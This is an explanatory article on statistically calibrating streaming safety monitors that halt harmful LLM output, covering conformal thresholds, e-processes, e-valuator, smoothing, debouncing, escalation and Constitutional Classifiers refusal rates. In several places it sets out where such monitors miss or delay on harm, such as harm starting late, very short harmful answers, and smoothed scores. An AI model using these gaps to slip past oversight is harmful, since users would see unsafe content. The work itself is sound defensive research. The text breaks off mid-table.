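All of these methods assume that the calibration generations and the future harmless ones are *exchangeable*, meaning that for any given set of generations, every order is equally likely. Independent draws from one fixed source are exchangeable. The image experiment met this assumption by design, because the same frozen model produced every image from its own random starting noise. The assumption can fail for a chatbot, because its users and their questions change.

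The monitor must also be fixed before calibration. If an operator trains it on the calibration generations, it may learn to give them low scores. The threshold will then be too low for new generations.

The 1 − delta guarantee requires the calibration cases to be independent of each other, as Gao points out, and not just exchangeable. If an operator samples ten answers to each of 30 harmless prompts, the set contains only 30 independent cases, because answers to the same prompt resemble each other. The set therefore falls short of the minimum of 299, even though it has 300 answers.

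Even when the assumptions hold, the guarantee only limits the false halt rate across all harmless generations, so the false halts can still fall mostly on one subject, such as toxicology. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* describes how to address this by calibrating each group separately. At an alpha of 1%, every group then needs at least 99 harmless generations of its own. The monitor must also be able to identify the group when it applies the threshold. It can often identify the subject from the prompt, but the length of the answer is not available until the generation ends.

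### The noisiest look sets the threshold

A single threshold has to be high enough for the look where harmless scores vary most. Suppose a monitor makes four looks at each of 1,000 harmless generations. At the first look, when it has little text to judge, nine generations score above 0.90. At the later looks, none scores above 0.60. With an alpha of 1%, the conformal threshold is about 0.90 at all four looks.

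Suppose a harmful answer scores 0.20 at the first look and 0.85 at the other three. The monitor lets it through, although no harmless generation in the calibration set came close to 0.85 after the first look. Lowering the threshold to 0.60 for the last three looks would catch it without adding any false halts in the calibration set. Dropping the first look would also work, but then the monitor could not halt a generation that early.

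Schirmer and colleagues acknowledge that their single threshold ignores how scores change over time. A threshold can still vary by look when each generation is reduced to one number. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026), a paper on monitoring robots, gets such a threshold by measuring how far each score departs from the average successful run at that step and calibrating the largest departure.

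## Can a monitor look at any moment without a schedule?

An operator who calibrates a threshold by replaying complete generations must decide in advance when the monitor will check, because the replay has to follow the same rules as live use. In theory, a monitor can work without a schedule by keeping a running measure of the evidence that a generation is harmful and halting when that measure reaches 1/alpha, however often it checks. This works only if the operator knows the distribution of scores for harmless generations, which in practice they have to estimate.

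### Wald's running ratio

Wald's *sequential probability ratio test* compares two explanations of the same data, which for a monitor are that the generation is harmful and that it is harmless. At each look, the monitor divides the probability of the new result if the generation is harmful by its probability if the generation is harmless. It then multiplies the answer into a running product called the *likelihood ratio*. A ratio of 10 means that the results so far are ten times as probable if the generation is harmful as if it is harmless.

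Suppose a monitor reads each new chunk of text and flags 60% of the chunks in harmful generations and 20% of those in harmless ones, and the chunks are independent. Each flagged chunk multiplies the likelihood ratio by 60/20 = 3, and each unflagged chunk multiplies it by 40/80 = 0.5. With an alpha of 5%, the monitor halts when the ratio reaches 1/0.05 = 20.

| Look | Result | Multiply by | Ratio |
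|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No flag | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | Flag | 3 | 1.5 |
| 3 | Flag | 3 | 4.5 |
| 4 | No flag | 0.5 | 2.25 |
| 5 | Flag | 3 | 6.75 |
| 6 | Flag | 3 | 20.25 |

The monitor halts this generation at the sixth look. No single flag is enough to halt it, because one in five chunks gets flagged even in harmless text.

Wald's test also has a lower threshold, where the tester stops and accepts the harmless explanation. For a 5% false-alarm rate and a 10% miss rate, his formulas put the upper threshold at about 18 and the lower one at about 0.105. A factory inspector can pass a batch when the ratio reaches the lower threshold. A monitor that did the same would stop checking after four unflagged chunks, when the ratio is 0.06, and would miss anything harmful that came later. A monitor therefore needs only the upper threshold.

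### Why halting at 1/alpha limits false halts

The ratio can also be read as the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and bets that the generation is harmful. A flag triples the money, and an unflagged chunk halves it. If the generation is harmless, the gambler neither gains nor loses on average, because 20% × 3 + 80% × 0.5 = 1.

Suppose 1,000 gamblers start with $1,000 between them, and each bets on a different harmless generation and leaves as soon as they have at least $20. No rule for leaving can make a fair game profitable, so at any later look they still have $1,000 between them on average, including the money taken by those who left. Everyone who left took at least $20 and nobody can owe money, so on average at most 50 gamblers (50 × $20 = $1,000) can have left. A gambler leaves when the monitor halts their generation, so the monitor has halted at most 5% of the harmless generations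 on average.

The argument works for any alpha:

P(the ratio ever reaches 1/alpha) ≤ alpha

This is *Ville's inequality*, which Jean Ville published in 1939. The bound doesn't depend on how many times the monitor looks. Even on harmless text, a z-score will eventually cross any constant threshold, but this ratio tends towards zero, so later looks add fewer and fewer false halts.

Statisticians call any measure with this property an *e-process*. It is never negative, and its average over harmless generations is at most 1 no matter when checking stops. *Online LLM watermark detection via e-processes* (2026) applies the 1/alpha rule token by token to find watermarks, hidden statistical patterns that mark text as a model's work. The error guarantee holds under any stopping rule, such as giving up after 1,000 tokens or when the measure drops below 0.1.

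A monitor with a true e-process can also look again because the last score was high, which would invalidate an alpha-spending calculation. It only has to fix the multipliers for each look before seeing the result. If the monitor switches to shorter chunks, the multipliers must come from the flag rates for chunks of that length.

### Each bet must be fair given the earlier ones

The argument requires the bet to be fair for a gambler who knows everything that has happened so far in the current generation, not just fair on average over all harmless generations.

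Suppose that 20% of harmless generations discuss poisons, and that the monitor flags every chunk of these generations and none of the others. The flag rate at each look is still 20%. But three flags in a row raise the ratio to 27, so the monitor halts every poison-related generation at the third look. The false halt rate is therefore 20%, four times the limit.

The remedy is to use the probability of each result given the earlier ones. In this example, a harmless generation with one flag is certain to get another, so the second flag should multiply the ratio by 0.6/1 = 0.6, not by 3. An e-process can therefore handle correlated scores, but only if the operator knows how they are correlated in harmless text. A watermark's designer can often work out how unmarked text should score, but nobody can do the same for every harmless answer a chatbot might give.

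The null hypothesis also has to be the one the operator cares about. *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (Lee, Han and Kim, 2026) uses e-processes to decide when a model has reasoned for long enough. After each chunk of reasoning, Lee and colleagues measure how settled the model's answer is and bet that this measure will exceed its recent average. The method needs no calibration data, and with at most half of the usual tokens it got 57% of mathematics problems right, while the best of three methods calibrated on 50 problems got 44%. But alpha limits only the chance of wrongly concluding that the measure is rising. As Lee and colleagues acknowledge, it does not limit the chance of stopping on a wrong answer. A safety monitor built this way could wrongly halt the gardener's answer, and alpha would not limit the chance of this because the answer's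 score did rise, from 0.15 to 0.71.

Another weakness is that a harmless beginning lowers the ratio, which delays a halt if harm starts later. After ten unflagged chunks, the ratio in the example is about 0.001, and it then takes ten flags in a row to reach 20. The gambler can instead split the dollar into 16 equal stakes and start betting one at each of 16 looks. The total is still an e-process, because an average of e-processes is an e-process. If harm begins at the eleventh look and the monitor flags every chunk from then on, the total passes 20 after five flags.

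### What it costs to have no schedule

Ville's inequality gives an upper limit on the false halt rate, and the actual rate is usually lower. The table shows the exact rates for the flagging monitor, with independent chunks and a threshold of 20.

| Maximum number of looks | False halt rate | Harmful generations caught |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.8% | 21.6% |
| 10 | 2.6% | 71.6% |
| 16 | 3.2% | 89.6% |
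| No limit | about 3.5% | 100% |

The operator allowed a false-halt rate of 5%, but the rate is only 0.8% for generations that end after four looks. A boundary designed for four looks could have used more of the 5% and caught more harm.

Sokolova and Sokolov compared an e-process with an O'Brien-Fleming-type boundary in simulated clinical trials with up to 200 patients per group, a one-sided alpha of 2.5%, and response rates of 45% with the treatment and 30% without it. With 20 planned looks, the boundary detected the benefit in 86.1% of trials and the e-process in 72.3%. With five looks, the figures were 87.0% and 68.6%. When the treatment was useless, the e-process wrongly declared a benefit in only about 1% of trials. When the treatment worked, both methods used about 140 patients per group on average with 20 looks.

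The difference in power between the e-process and the planned boundary depends on how easy the effect is to detect. When the response rates were 30% and 10%, the e-process had 97.8% power with five looks, 2.1 percentage points less than the planned boundary. When the rates were 40% and 30%, it had 26.2% power, 28.5 points less.

An e-process also requires a guess about what the effect will look like, which determines how much to bet. In the main simulation, the best stake was 31% of the gambler's money on each pair of patients. Staking 10% cut the power from about 72% to 12%, because the money grew too slowly, and staking 50% cut it to 59%. The false-positive rate stayed below 2.5% in every case. For a monitor, a wrong guess about the scores harmful text will get would likewise cause more misses but not more false halts.

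Sokolova and Sokolov also report that the advantage reverses when researchers look at the data after every pair of patients, with 75% power for the e-process and 10% for the planned boundary. That result is doubtful. Their recalibration failed, leaving the boundary with a false-positive rate of 4.3% instead of the intended 2.5%. In theory, an O'Brien-Fleming boundary loses little power from extra looks, because its last threshold rises only to 2.24 even with unlimited looks. The low power probably comes from applying a z-score to the first few patients, where the bell curve is a poor approximation.

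### A lower threshold when the length is limited

A chatbot's answers have a maximum length, even if nobody knows where a given answer will end. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (de la Peña, Klass and colleagues, 2026) shows how to use such a limit. It accounts for all the gamblers' money at the last look, which explains why part of alpha goes unused.

In the example with ten looks, about 26 of the 1,000 gamblers have left by the end. At $20 each, they took $511. They also took another $205 in total because the ratio often jumps past 20 (three flags in a row take it straight to 27). The gamblers still playing hold the remaining $284. Only the $511 corresponds to false halts, so the monitor's false halt rate is about 2.6%, or 51.1% of its 5% allowance. In other designs, money can also disappear because the bets are worse than fair.

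When the measure is a true likelihood ratio of harmful to safe, its average over safe generations, counting halted ones as zero, also gives the miss rate. Here 28.4% of harmful generations have not been halted by the tenth look, which matches the 71.6% halted in the table.

If no generation can have more than ten looks, the operator can lower the threshold to 13.5. The false halt rate rises to 4.2%, still within the limit, and the monitor catches 77.3% of harmful generations instead of 71.6%.

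de la Peña and colleagues give a similar example, testing whether a coin lands heads 60% of the time or 50%, with at most 150 tosses. The threshold falls from 20 to 13.15 and the power rises from 64% to 71%. When the alternative is 90% heads and there are at most 50 tosses, power is above 99.9% with either threshold, so the lower one hardly helps.

The lower threshold is valid only up to the planned maximum. In another of the paper's examples, a test of whether the source of some data has changed, the threshold was 11.2 for at most 200 observations. If the test continued indefinitely with that threshold, its false-positive rate could rise from 5% to as much as an estimated 8.3%. An operator who raises the token limit must therefore recalculate the threshold.

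### Estimating the ratio from past runs

All of this assumes that the operator knows the probabilities. E-valuator, a method by Sadhuka and colleagues (first released in December 2025, revised in May 2026), estimates them from labelled data. It is used to detect failing agent runs instead of harmful generations, and another model, the *verifier*, scores the run after each step.

For each step, e-valuator trains a simple classifier to predict from all the scores so far whether the run will fail. Bayes' rule turns this prediction into a likelihood ratio:

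ratio = (probability of failure / probability of success) × (share of runs that succeed / share that fail)

If the classifier gives an 80% chance of failure and half of all runs fail, the ratio is 4 × 1 = 4. If only 10% of runs fail, the same prediction gives 4 × 9 = 36, because much stronger evidence is needed to raise the chance of failure to 80% from 10% than to raise it from 50%. Using all the scores so far accounts for correlation between steps. If the classifier's probabilities were the true ones, no other e-process would have a faster-growing average logarithm on failing runs.

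With estimated probabilities, the 1/alpha guarantee no longer holds. If the flagging monitor's true flag rate on harmless text is 25%, not the 20% the operator estimated, the gambler's money grows by 12.5% per look on average, since 25% × 3 + 75% × 0.5 = 1.125. At a threshold of 20, the false halt rate reaches 7.6% within 16 looks, above the 5% limit. In E-valuator, each step's classifier also makes its own errors, so the ratio may not be a fair bet from one step to the next.

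Sadhuka and colleagues tested a version that keeps the 1/alpha threshold until the last step, then randomly lowers it to use more of the false halt allowance. This version exceeded its false halt limit at some settings on four of six datasets.

E-valuator therefore calibrates its threshold as well. It records the highest ratio in each successful run of a separate calibration set and applies the order-statistic rule. The guarantee then holds even if the ratios are wrong, but it comes from the calibration rather than Ville's inequality. The operator must again replay complete runs under the live monitor's rules. The ratio can still provide a better score, but a threshold set on the highest score already covers every look without an e-process, as *Detect Early, Escalate Rarely* (2026) points out for a detector of AI-generated video.

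The table shows how much it added with a false halt limit of 40% on HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that require several pieces of information.

| Method | False halt rate | Failing runs caught |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score, halting when the stated chance of success falls below 40% | 60% | 84% |
| Estimated ratio, threshold from Ville's inequality | 41% | 84% |
| E-valuator | 31% | 78% |
| Raw score, calibrated threshold | 12% | 36% |

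E-valuator caught more than twice as many failing runs as the calibrated raw score, but it used much more of the allowance. Combining the two raw-score rows gives a fairer comparison. An operator who applied the looser raw threshold to a random 40% of runs and the stricter one to the rest would have a false halt rate of about 31% and catch about 55% of failing runs. By this estimate, slightly more than half of e-valuator's 42-point advantage comes from the ratio, and the rest from using more of the allowance.

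E-valuator also saved computing time. On MATH, a set of competition problems, it halted failing runs after an average of 5.5 steps at a 30% limit, while the other methods took at least 6.8. With early halting, the agent kept 86% of its original accuracy using 84% of the tokens. The other methods needed more than 98% of the tokens for similar accuracy.

### One threshold against two versions of e-valuator

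Schirmer and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion in July 2026. They compared four monitors using the same scores and calibration data. Two applied a single calibrated threshold to the raw score, one with a guarantee that holds on average (CRC) and the other with a guarantee that holds for most calibration sets (UCB). The other two were versions of e-valuator, one with a threshold of 1/alpha ("anytime") and one with a calibrated threshold ("PAC").

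They used three datasets:

- On MATH, the monitors had to catch wrong solutions. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 90% of the problems and Mistral-7B, a much weaker model, solved 26%. A model trained to judge mathematical reasoning scored each step.
- FineHarm contains single answers, some of them harmful. A small model trained on the dataset's own token-by-token labels scored the text.
- Anthropic Red Teaming contains conversations in which people tried to make a model misbehave. Llama Guard, a general safety classifier, scored the conversation after each turn.

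All four monitors kept false halts within the limit, except that the anytime version exceeded the strict limits of 5% and 10% on Mistral's solutions, as one would expect if its estimated ratios were inaccurate. It had the highest power at these limits only because it exceeded them.

*A Simpler Method to Monitor Models*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives approximate results for CRC and e-valuator at a 20% limit. Delay is the average share of the generation completed before a correct halt.

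| Dataset | Caught: single threshold | Caught: e-valuator | Delay: single threshold | Delay: e-valuator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Mistral-7B | 80% | 80% | 35% | 40% |
| MATH, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75% | 76% | 40% | 49% |
| FineHarm | 99.5% | 99.5% | 14% | 14% |
| Red Teaming | 32% | 54% | 26% | 55% |

On MATH, the single threshold caught about as many wrong solutions, and sooner. FineHarm left almost no room for improvement. But on Red Teaming, the single threshold missed 22 percentage points more of the harmful conversations.

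The delays on Red Teaming are hard to compare because each monitor's average covers only the conversations it caught. If e-valuator caught the same 32% just as early, after 26% of the conversation, its overall average of 55% would mean that it caught the other 22% after about 97%, when almost all of the harmful text was already written. More likely, e-valuator was also slower on some of the conversations that both monitors caught. Either way, a user reading along would have seen much of the harmful content in the additional cases.

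The quality of the scores mattered more than the choice of monitor. Schirmer and colleagues replaced the MATH verifier with Mistral's own token probabilities, which require no extra computation. All four monitors then performed worse, and the share of wrong solutions caught at a 30% limit fell from over 90% to about 50%.

### Why the two papers disagree

Sadhuka and colleagues found that the ratio was essential, while Schirmer and colleagues found that it usually made little difference. Some of the disagreement probably comes from the verifiers, which were weak in the e-valuator paper. On HotpotQA, the verifier ranked a successful run above a failing one only about 65% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Combining several weak scores can help a great deal. With a strong verifier, one bad score is often enough, and waiting for more evidence only delays the halt. The results on FineHarm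 and Red Teaming fit this explanation, since e-valuator helped only where the scores were poor.

The format of the scores may also matter. On HotpotQA, the verifier wrote its scores as text, and ties among them may be why the calibrated raw score used so little of the 40% allowance. A ratio based on several scores takes more distinct values. Schirmer and colleagues took probabilities directly from their verifiers, so they could set thresholds more finely. Score format cannot be the whole explanation, because e-valuator was also faster on MATH in its own paper, where the verifier did not write its scores as text.

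Both papers used MATH, but their experiments were quite different. Sadhuka and colleagues used an older verifier to monitor Claude Sonnet 4, which solved 57% of the problems in their set-up. They also measured speed differently, as the average number of steps before a failing run is halted. If that average counts missed runs at their full length, a monitor that catches more failing runs will look faster. Schirmer and colleagues left missed runs out, which can make such a monitor look slower.

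The calibration rules also differed. Sadhuka and colleagues calibrated the raw score only for a high-probability guarantee, whereas Schirmer and colleagues also tested the less strict average guarantee, under which the monitor caught more. E-valuator must also use half of its calibration data to train the classifiers and half to set the threshold, while a single threshold can be set using all of the harmless examples.

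E-valuator may have another advantage that neither paper tested separately. Its classifier for the eighth step is trained only on runs that last at least eight steps. Suppose half of all runs fail, but 80% of those that reach the eighth step do. Even if the scores carry no information, the ratio at that step is about 4, which is enough to cross the 1/alpha threshold of 2.5 at a 40% limit. A single threshold on the raw score cannot use a run's length this way. If successful attacks tend to take more turns, this could help explain why e-valuator caught more of the Red Teaming conversations and caught them late. People whose harmless conversations run long would then also face more false halts.

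The single threshold is the better starting point for an operator with a good verifier. It needs only harmless generations for calibration, while e-valuator also needs labelled harmful ones that reach each step, and these are scarce when harm is rare. With a weak verifier, e-valuator may catch considerably more, which helps if late halts are still useful. But the comparisons above used limits of 20% to 40%, and a chatbot's operator may need one below 1%. At that level, a calibrated threshold depends on the few harmless generations with the highest scores or ratios, so an advantage at 40% may not hold.

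## What do smoothing, debouncing and second checks do to the false halt rate?

To limit false halts, published monitors for streamed text smooth the score, require more than one flag, check less often, or send flagged generations to a second monitor. They rarely divide an error budget among their checks. These four methods work well against isolated spikes in the score but help much less when a harmless generation scores high for a long stretch, and most of them delay the halt.

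### Averaging neighbouring scores

Anthropic uses monitors called Constitutional Classifiers to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a version with a *linear probe*, which scores each token using a weighted sum of the model's internal activations. The score is a *logit*, the logarithm of the odds that the exchange is harmful, so a score of 0 means a 50% probability. During training, the researchers average the logits over a sliding window of 16 tokens.

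Suppose the tokens of a harmless answer score −4 (a probability of about 2%), except for one that spikes to +4 (98%). With a threshold of 0 and no averaging, the monitor halts the answer. If the monitor averages over 16 tokens, a window that contains the spike scores only (15 × −4 + 4) / 16 = −3.5, or about 3%, so the answer continues. But if the text turns harmful and every token from then on scores +4, the averaging monitor halts at the ninth harmful token instead of the first.

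Averaging also makes neighbouring looks more alike, because successive 16-token windows share 15 tokens. An 800-token answer has 785 windows, at most 50 of which don't overlap. If the token scores are independent, the effective number of looks (the number of independent looks that would give the same false halt rate) is between 50 and 785.

Averaging helps less when the token scores are more correlated. Averaging 16 scores cuts the standard deviation by 75% if they are independent, but by only 5% if every pair has a correlation of 0.9. A long harmless passage about poisoning symptoms may score high throughout, so its average will be high too.

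Cunningham and colleagues compared window sizes after setting each one's threshold to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT logs. Windows of around 16 tokens let fewer harmful exchanges through than shorter or longer ones. Fixing the refusal rate makes the comparison fair, because smoothing alone changes how often scores cross a given threshold.

They also changed the training penalty to put most weight on the tokens that the probe scores as most likely to be harmful. A single high score in a harmless exchange therefore adds a large penalty in training, just as it can cause a false halt in use. Smoothing and weighting together worked better than either alone.

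### A million tokens of harmless code

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested several kinds of averaging on long prompts, mostly computer code, with a mean length of over 900,000 tokens. Their probes check users' prompts, not the model's output, for requests to help with cyberattacks. Many of the probes use the highest score anywhere in the prompt, so they have the same problem as a monitor that can halt at any token.

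| How the probe combines token scores | False positives, short prompts | False positives, long prompts | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest single-token scores | 1.12% | 82.14% | 0% |
| Highest exponential moving average | 1.01% | 13.55% | 1.73% |
| Highest average over 10 tokens | 0.7% | 1.23% | 3.03% |
| Average over the whole prompt | 1.05% | 0.5% | 99.13% |

An *exponential moving average* is a weighted average of the newest score and the previous average. It is convenient because the monitor stores only one number, and Cunningham and colleagues use one when their probe is running. Kramár and colleagues give the newest score a weight of one half, so a single spike moves the average halfway to the spike's value. Averaging over a ten-token window dilutes the spike more. Averaging over the whole prompt dilutes every spike, including one caused by a short attack buried in code.

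The probes in the table also differ in other ways, so averaging does not explain all of the gap. Another probe that used single-token scores had only 1.85% false positives on long prompts. The thresholds matter too, since Kramár and colleagues chose them using only short prompts. In their results, an older design, the attention probe, had almost no false positives on long prompts but missed 88% of the attacks, which contradicts their statement that it over-triggers on long inputs.

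### Two flags in a row

Qwen3Guard-Stream, a monitor from Alibaba, labels each token safe, controversial or unsafe. It flags a response only when it labels two consecutive tokens controversial or unsafe. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) calls this *debouncing*, a term from electronics, where a circuit ignores a switch's brief flickering.

Suppose a monitor checks a generation 100 times, with a 1% false alarm rate at each check, and the checks are independent. If it halts at the first flag, the false halt rate is 63.4%. If it halts only after two consecutive flags, the rate is 0.98%. This is close to the upper bound of 0.99%, which comes from multiplying the 99 pairs of consecutive checks by the 1% × 1% = 0.01% chance that both checks in a pair are flagged.

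Now suppose false flags cluster. The per-look rate is still 1%, but after a false flag the next look also gives one 90% of the time, so false flags come in runs of ten on average. Halting at the first flag gives a false halt rate of 10.4%, and requiring two in a row lowers it only to 9.3%.

| Halting rule | 100 independent looks | 1,000 independent looks | 100 strongly correlated looks |
|---|---|---|---|
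| One flag | 63.4% | over 99.9% | 10.4% |
| Two flags in a row | 1.0% | 9.4% | 9.3% |
| Two flags in total | 26.4% | over 99.9% | 9.4% |

Debouncing reduces the effective number of looks from 100 to about one when the looks are independent, but it removes only about a tenth of the false halts when they are strongly correlated.

Real false flags are a mixture of the two. In an intermediate version of *HaloGuard 2.0*, 37.4% of false positives came within the first three tokens of the response. The first token scored 0.59 on average in responses that the monitor later flagged falsely, compared with 0.24 in other safe responses. So early in the response, the monitor must have been reacting mainly to the prompt. Because the prompt stays the same at every check, requiring a second flag gives little protection against that kind of error. The designers instead retrained the monitor on pairs of safe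 and unsafe answers to the same prompt, and false positives fell by 38% from the original version to the released one.

The delay from debouncing depends on how consistently the monitor flags harmful text. If it flags each harmful token with 90% probability, independently of the others, requiring two flags in a row halts the generation after 2.3 harmful tokens on average, compared with 1.1 when one flag is enough. At 20%, requiring two in a row takes 30 tokens on average, compared with 5 for one.

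Qwen3Guard-Stream's first flag fell in the marked sentence for about 86% of the 813 annotated unsafe responses described earlier. Its *F1* score, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of harmful responses caught, was about two points below that of a sister model that reads the complete response. These results are for the monitor as a whole, so they don't show the effect of debouncing alone.

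### Counting flags across the whole answer

Li and colleagues halt a generation once the monitor has flagged k tokens in total, consecutive or not. They call this *delay-k*. It suits their monitor because, in harmful training sentences, they labelled only the nouns, verbs, adjectives and similar words as harmful, and left words like "the" and "with" as benign. Flags in harmful text are therefore likely to have gaps between them, and a rule that needed consecutive flags might wait a long time.

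As k rises, the share of halts that are correct goes from about 84% to 98%, while the share of harmful responses caught falls from about 99% to 91%. Because about 44% of the responses in the dataset are harmful, these figures imply that the false halt rate falls from about 15% to 1.5%. Raising the threshold for a single flag could also cut false halts, so these figures alone do not show that counting flags is the better method.

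The flag count never resets, so longer answers are more likely to be falsely halted. With independent looks at a 1% false alarm rate, a rule that halts at the fifth flag stops 0.3% of harmless generations within 100 looks, but 97% within 1,000. An operator could avoid this by counting only recent flags, or by raising the threshold k as the answer gets longer.

### Harmful answers of one or two tokens

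A rule that needs several flags cannot halt an answer that is too short to produce them. *HaloGuard 2.0* therefore halts if a single token has an estimated probability of harm of at least 0.975, or if two tokens in a row reach 0.70. The higher threshold is for very short harmful answers, and the lower one is for text that drifts gradually into harm. *HaloGuard 2.0* rejected longer runs and window averages for its English monitor because those rules scored well on benchmarks but could not stop a harmful answer of one to three tokens. Such answers are rare in most test sets, so missing them barely lowers the overall score.

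Adding a second way to halt can only increase false halts. Suppose a single harmless token scores at least 0.975 on 0.01% of looks and at least 0.70 on 1% of looks. Over 100 independent looks, each part of the rule alone would have a false halt rate of about 1%, and the two together would have a rate of about 2%. To stay within a 1% limit, an operator would have to raise at least one of the thresholds.

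The designers chose 0.975 and 0.70 because that pair gave the best results in a grid search on six benchmarks. Across the 12,347 responses in those benchmarks, the monitor falsely flagged 14.3% of the safe ones and missed 19.5% of the harmful ones. The false positive rate under the same rule ranged from 0% to 27% across the benchmarks. The multilingual version uses a different rule, three tokens in a row at 0.675, so it cannot stop a harmful answer of one or two tokens.

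### Looking only at the ends of sentences

A monitor that checks only when a sentence ends never scores an unfinished sentence, so a mid-sentence spike cannot cause a halt. In a timing test of *SentGuard*, which works this way, responses averaged 160 tokens and 16 looks. If looks were independent and each had a 1% false alarm rate, switching from one look per token to 16 looks would cut the false halt rate from 80% to 15%. The actual reduction is probably smaller, because neighbouring looks overlap.

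The drawback is that the monitor can't flag a harmful sentence until the model has finished writing it. SentGuard holds each sentence back until its check is complete. Each check took 36 milliseconds, usually less time than the model needed to write the next sentence.

Averaged over five benchmarks, SentGuard caught 90.5% of unsafe responses within their first two sentences and falsely flagged 7.41% of safe responses at some point. Those two sentences are counted from the start of the response, not from where the harm begins, so the 90.5% doesn't measure how quickly the monitor reacts to harm. The false halt rate ranged from 4.5% to 15.2% across the benchmarks, far above the 1% or less that many operators need.

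Checking less often is not enough if the monitor classifies partial text badly. The same experiments included three guards designed for complete responses: Qwen3Guard-Gen, WildGuard and LlamaGuard 3. Their F1 scores were between 92% and 95% on complete responses from StreamSafe, SentGuard's dataset. When they checked the same kind of responses sentence by sentence, they flagged between 45% and 59% of the safe ones at some point. SentGuard's average implies a rate of about 5% on this dataset. Training on partial StreamSafe responses gave SentGuard an advantage, but the comparison still shows that a guard that works well on complete responses can perform badly when it repeatedly checks unfinished text.

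### A second check instead of a halt

*Escalation* sends a flagged answer to a stronger check instead of halting it, so the first monitor can raise many false alarms without stopping anyone's answer. When the gardener's answer scores 0.71 at the second look, a larger model could read the question and the text so far, recognise safety advice and let the answer continue, and the gardener would notice at most a short pause.

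In the final system of Cunningham and colleagues, the linear probe reads every exchange at almost no cost, because the model has already computed the activations. If the probe's score passes a threshold, a larger classifier reads the exchange, and the system combines the two logits:

final score = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier

Suppose the probe gives +2 and the classifier gives −6. The final score is 1.1 − 2.7 = −1.6, which is below a threshold of 0, so the answer continues. In a month of real traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges but the system flagged only 0.05% for refusal, so fewer than one in a hundred escalations would have ended in a refusal.

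When a halt requires both monitors to flag the generation, the false halt rate cannot be higher than either monitor's alone, but the miss rate cannot be lower than either's, because a harmful generation that the first monitor misses never reaches the second. The operator therefore sets the first threshold low. In an earlier two-stage version, Cunningham and colleagues set it so that the first classifier flagged the vast majority of known harmful examples, which sent about 10% of traffic to the second.

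A second check helps most when the two monitors make different mistakes. If both react to the word "organophosphate", the second will confirm the first one's false alarm. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe's scores correlated less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other. They measured this on attempts to obtain harmful answers, so the correlation on harmless text may differ.

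Kramár and colleagues' system clears prompts with low probe scores, flags those with very high scores at once, and escalates only the uncertain ones to a language model. The second check therefore cannot correct a false flag on a harmless prompt with a very high probe score. Consulting Gemini 2.5 Flash on about 8% of prompts gave fewer weighted errors than the probe or Flash alone, though the margins of error were wide.

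Escalation also takes time, so the operator again has to choose between pausing the stream and sending unchecked text. If the second monitor checks the same generation several times, its false alarms accumulate too.

### How much did Anthropic's refusal rate fall?

Anthropic's summary of this work, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, reports that refusals of harmless queries fell by 87%, from 0.38% with the original 2025 system to 0.05% with the new one. The newer figure comes from traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 between 1 December 2025 and 1 January 2026, which the system scored in the background without blocking anything.

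The paper also contains a less dramatic comparison:

| System | Share of production queries refused | Computing cost, older system = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's newer implementation of the older system | 0.073% | 100 |
| One larger classifier that reads prompt and output together | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two classifiers with escalation | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 0.050% | 3.5 |

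The refusal rate fell by about a third from 0.073%. The final system refused slightly more than the two intermediate ones, and its main advantage over them was its much lower cost. These differences are uncertain because the systems protected different models at different times.

The abstracts of the January 2026 preprint and the version for the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026 both give 0.05% and a fortyfold reduction in compute. The gap between the 87% and one-third reductions therefore comes from the choice of baseline, not from a change between versions.

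The paper defines the 0.05% as the share of all queries, including harmful ones, that the system would refuse, so it is also not exactly a false halt rate. Since almost all traffic is harmless, the false halt rate that month was at most about 0.05%.

### Turning each rule into one number

None of these techniques limits the false halt rate by itself. As the example showed, requiring two flags in a row can give a false halt rate of 1% or 9% at the same per-look rate. To set a limit, the operator has to calibrate the whole rule on complete harmless generations, using the method described earlier for a single threshold. The operator again computes one number for each generation, the highest threshold at which the rule would still halt it.

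| Halting rule | Number to record for each generation | Gardener's answer |
|---|---|---|
| One score above the threshold | Highest score | 0.71 |
| Average of two neighbouring scores | Highest such average | 0.53 |
| Two scores in a row | Lower score of each neighbouring pair, then the highest of these | 0.34 |
| Two scores in total | Second-highest score | 0.34 |

With a threshold of 0.70, only the first rule would halt the gardener's answer. But the other rules also give lower numbers for most other harmless generations, so calibration would lower their thresholds too. Each of them improves on the first rule only if it catches more harm, or catches it sooner, at the same false halt rate.

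The same method works for a two-part rule like HaloGuard's if the operator moves both thresholds together, keeping the gap between them fixed. For escalation, each generation's number is its highest final score from the second check, or the lowest possible value if it never reaches that check. The operator must fix the first threshold beforehand and replay both stages together.

Most of the designers chose their settings for overall accuracy instead. Li and colleagues selected k by F1, and Kramár and colleagues minimised a weighted mix of errors in which a false positive on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a miss. Cunningham and colleagues came closest to calibrating the false halt rate when they set thresholds to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations. With that setting, their older design refused 0.073% of real traffic, almost twice the 0.038% refused by their single larger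 classifier, though both rates were below the target.

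## Which harms are missed or caught too late when false halts are held down?

A higher threshold produces fewer false halts but lets more harm through. The monitor never flags some harmful answers, and flags others only after the user has read the harmful part. It can also miss harm that starts late in an answer, because a long harmless opening keeps the score low or because the monitor has already stopped checking.

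### Three harmful answers

Suppose a monitor has a false halt rate of 2% at a threshold of 0.70 and 0.5% at a threshold of 0.90. The table shows three invented harmful answers, each 800 tokens long. The user sees the text as the model writes it, and the monitor checks it every 200 tokens.

| Answer | Harm starts at token | Scores at the four looks | Harmful tokens shown, threshold 0.70 | Harmful tokens shown, threshold 0.90 |
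|---|---|---|---|---|
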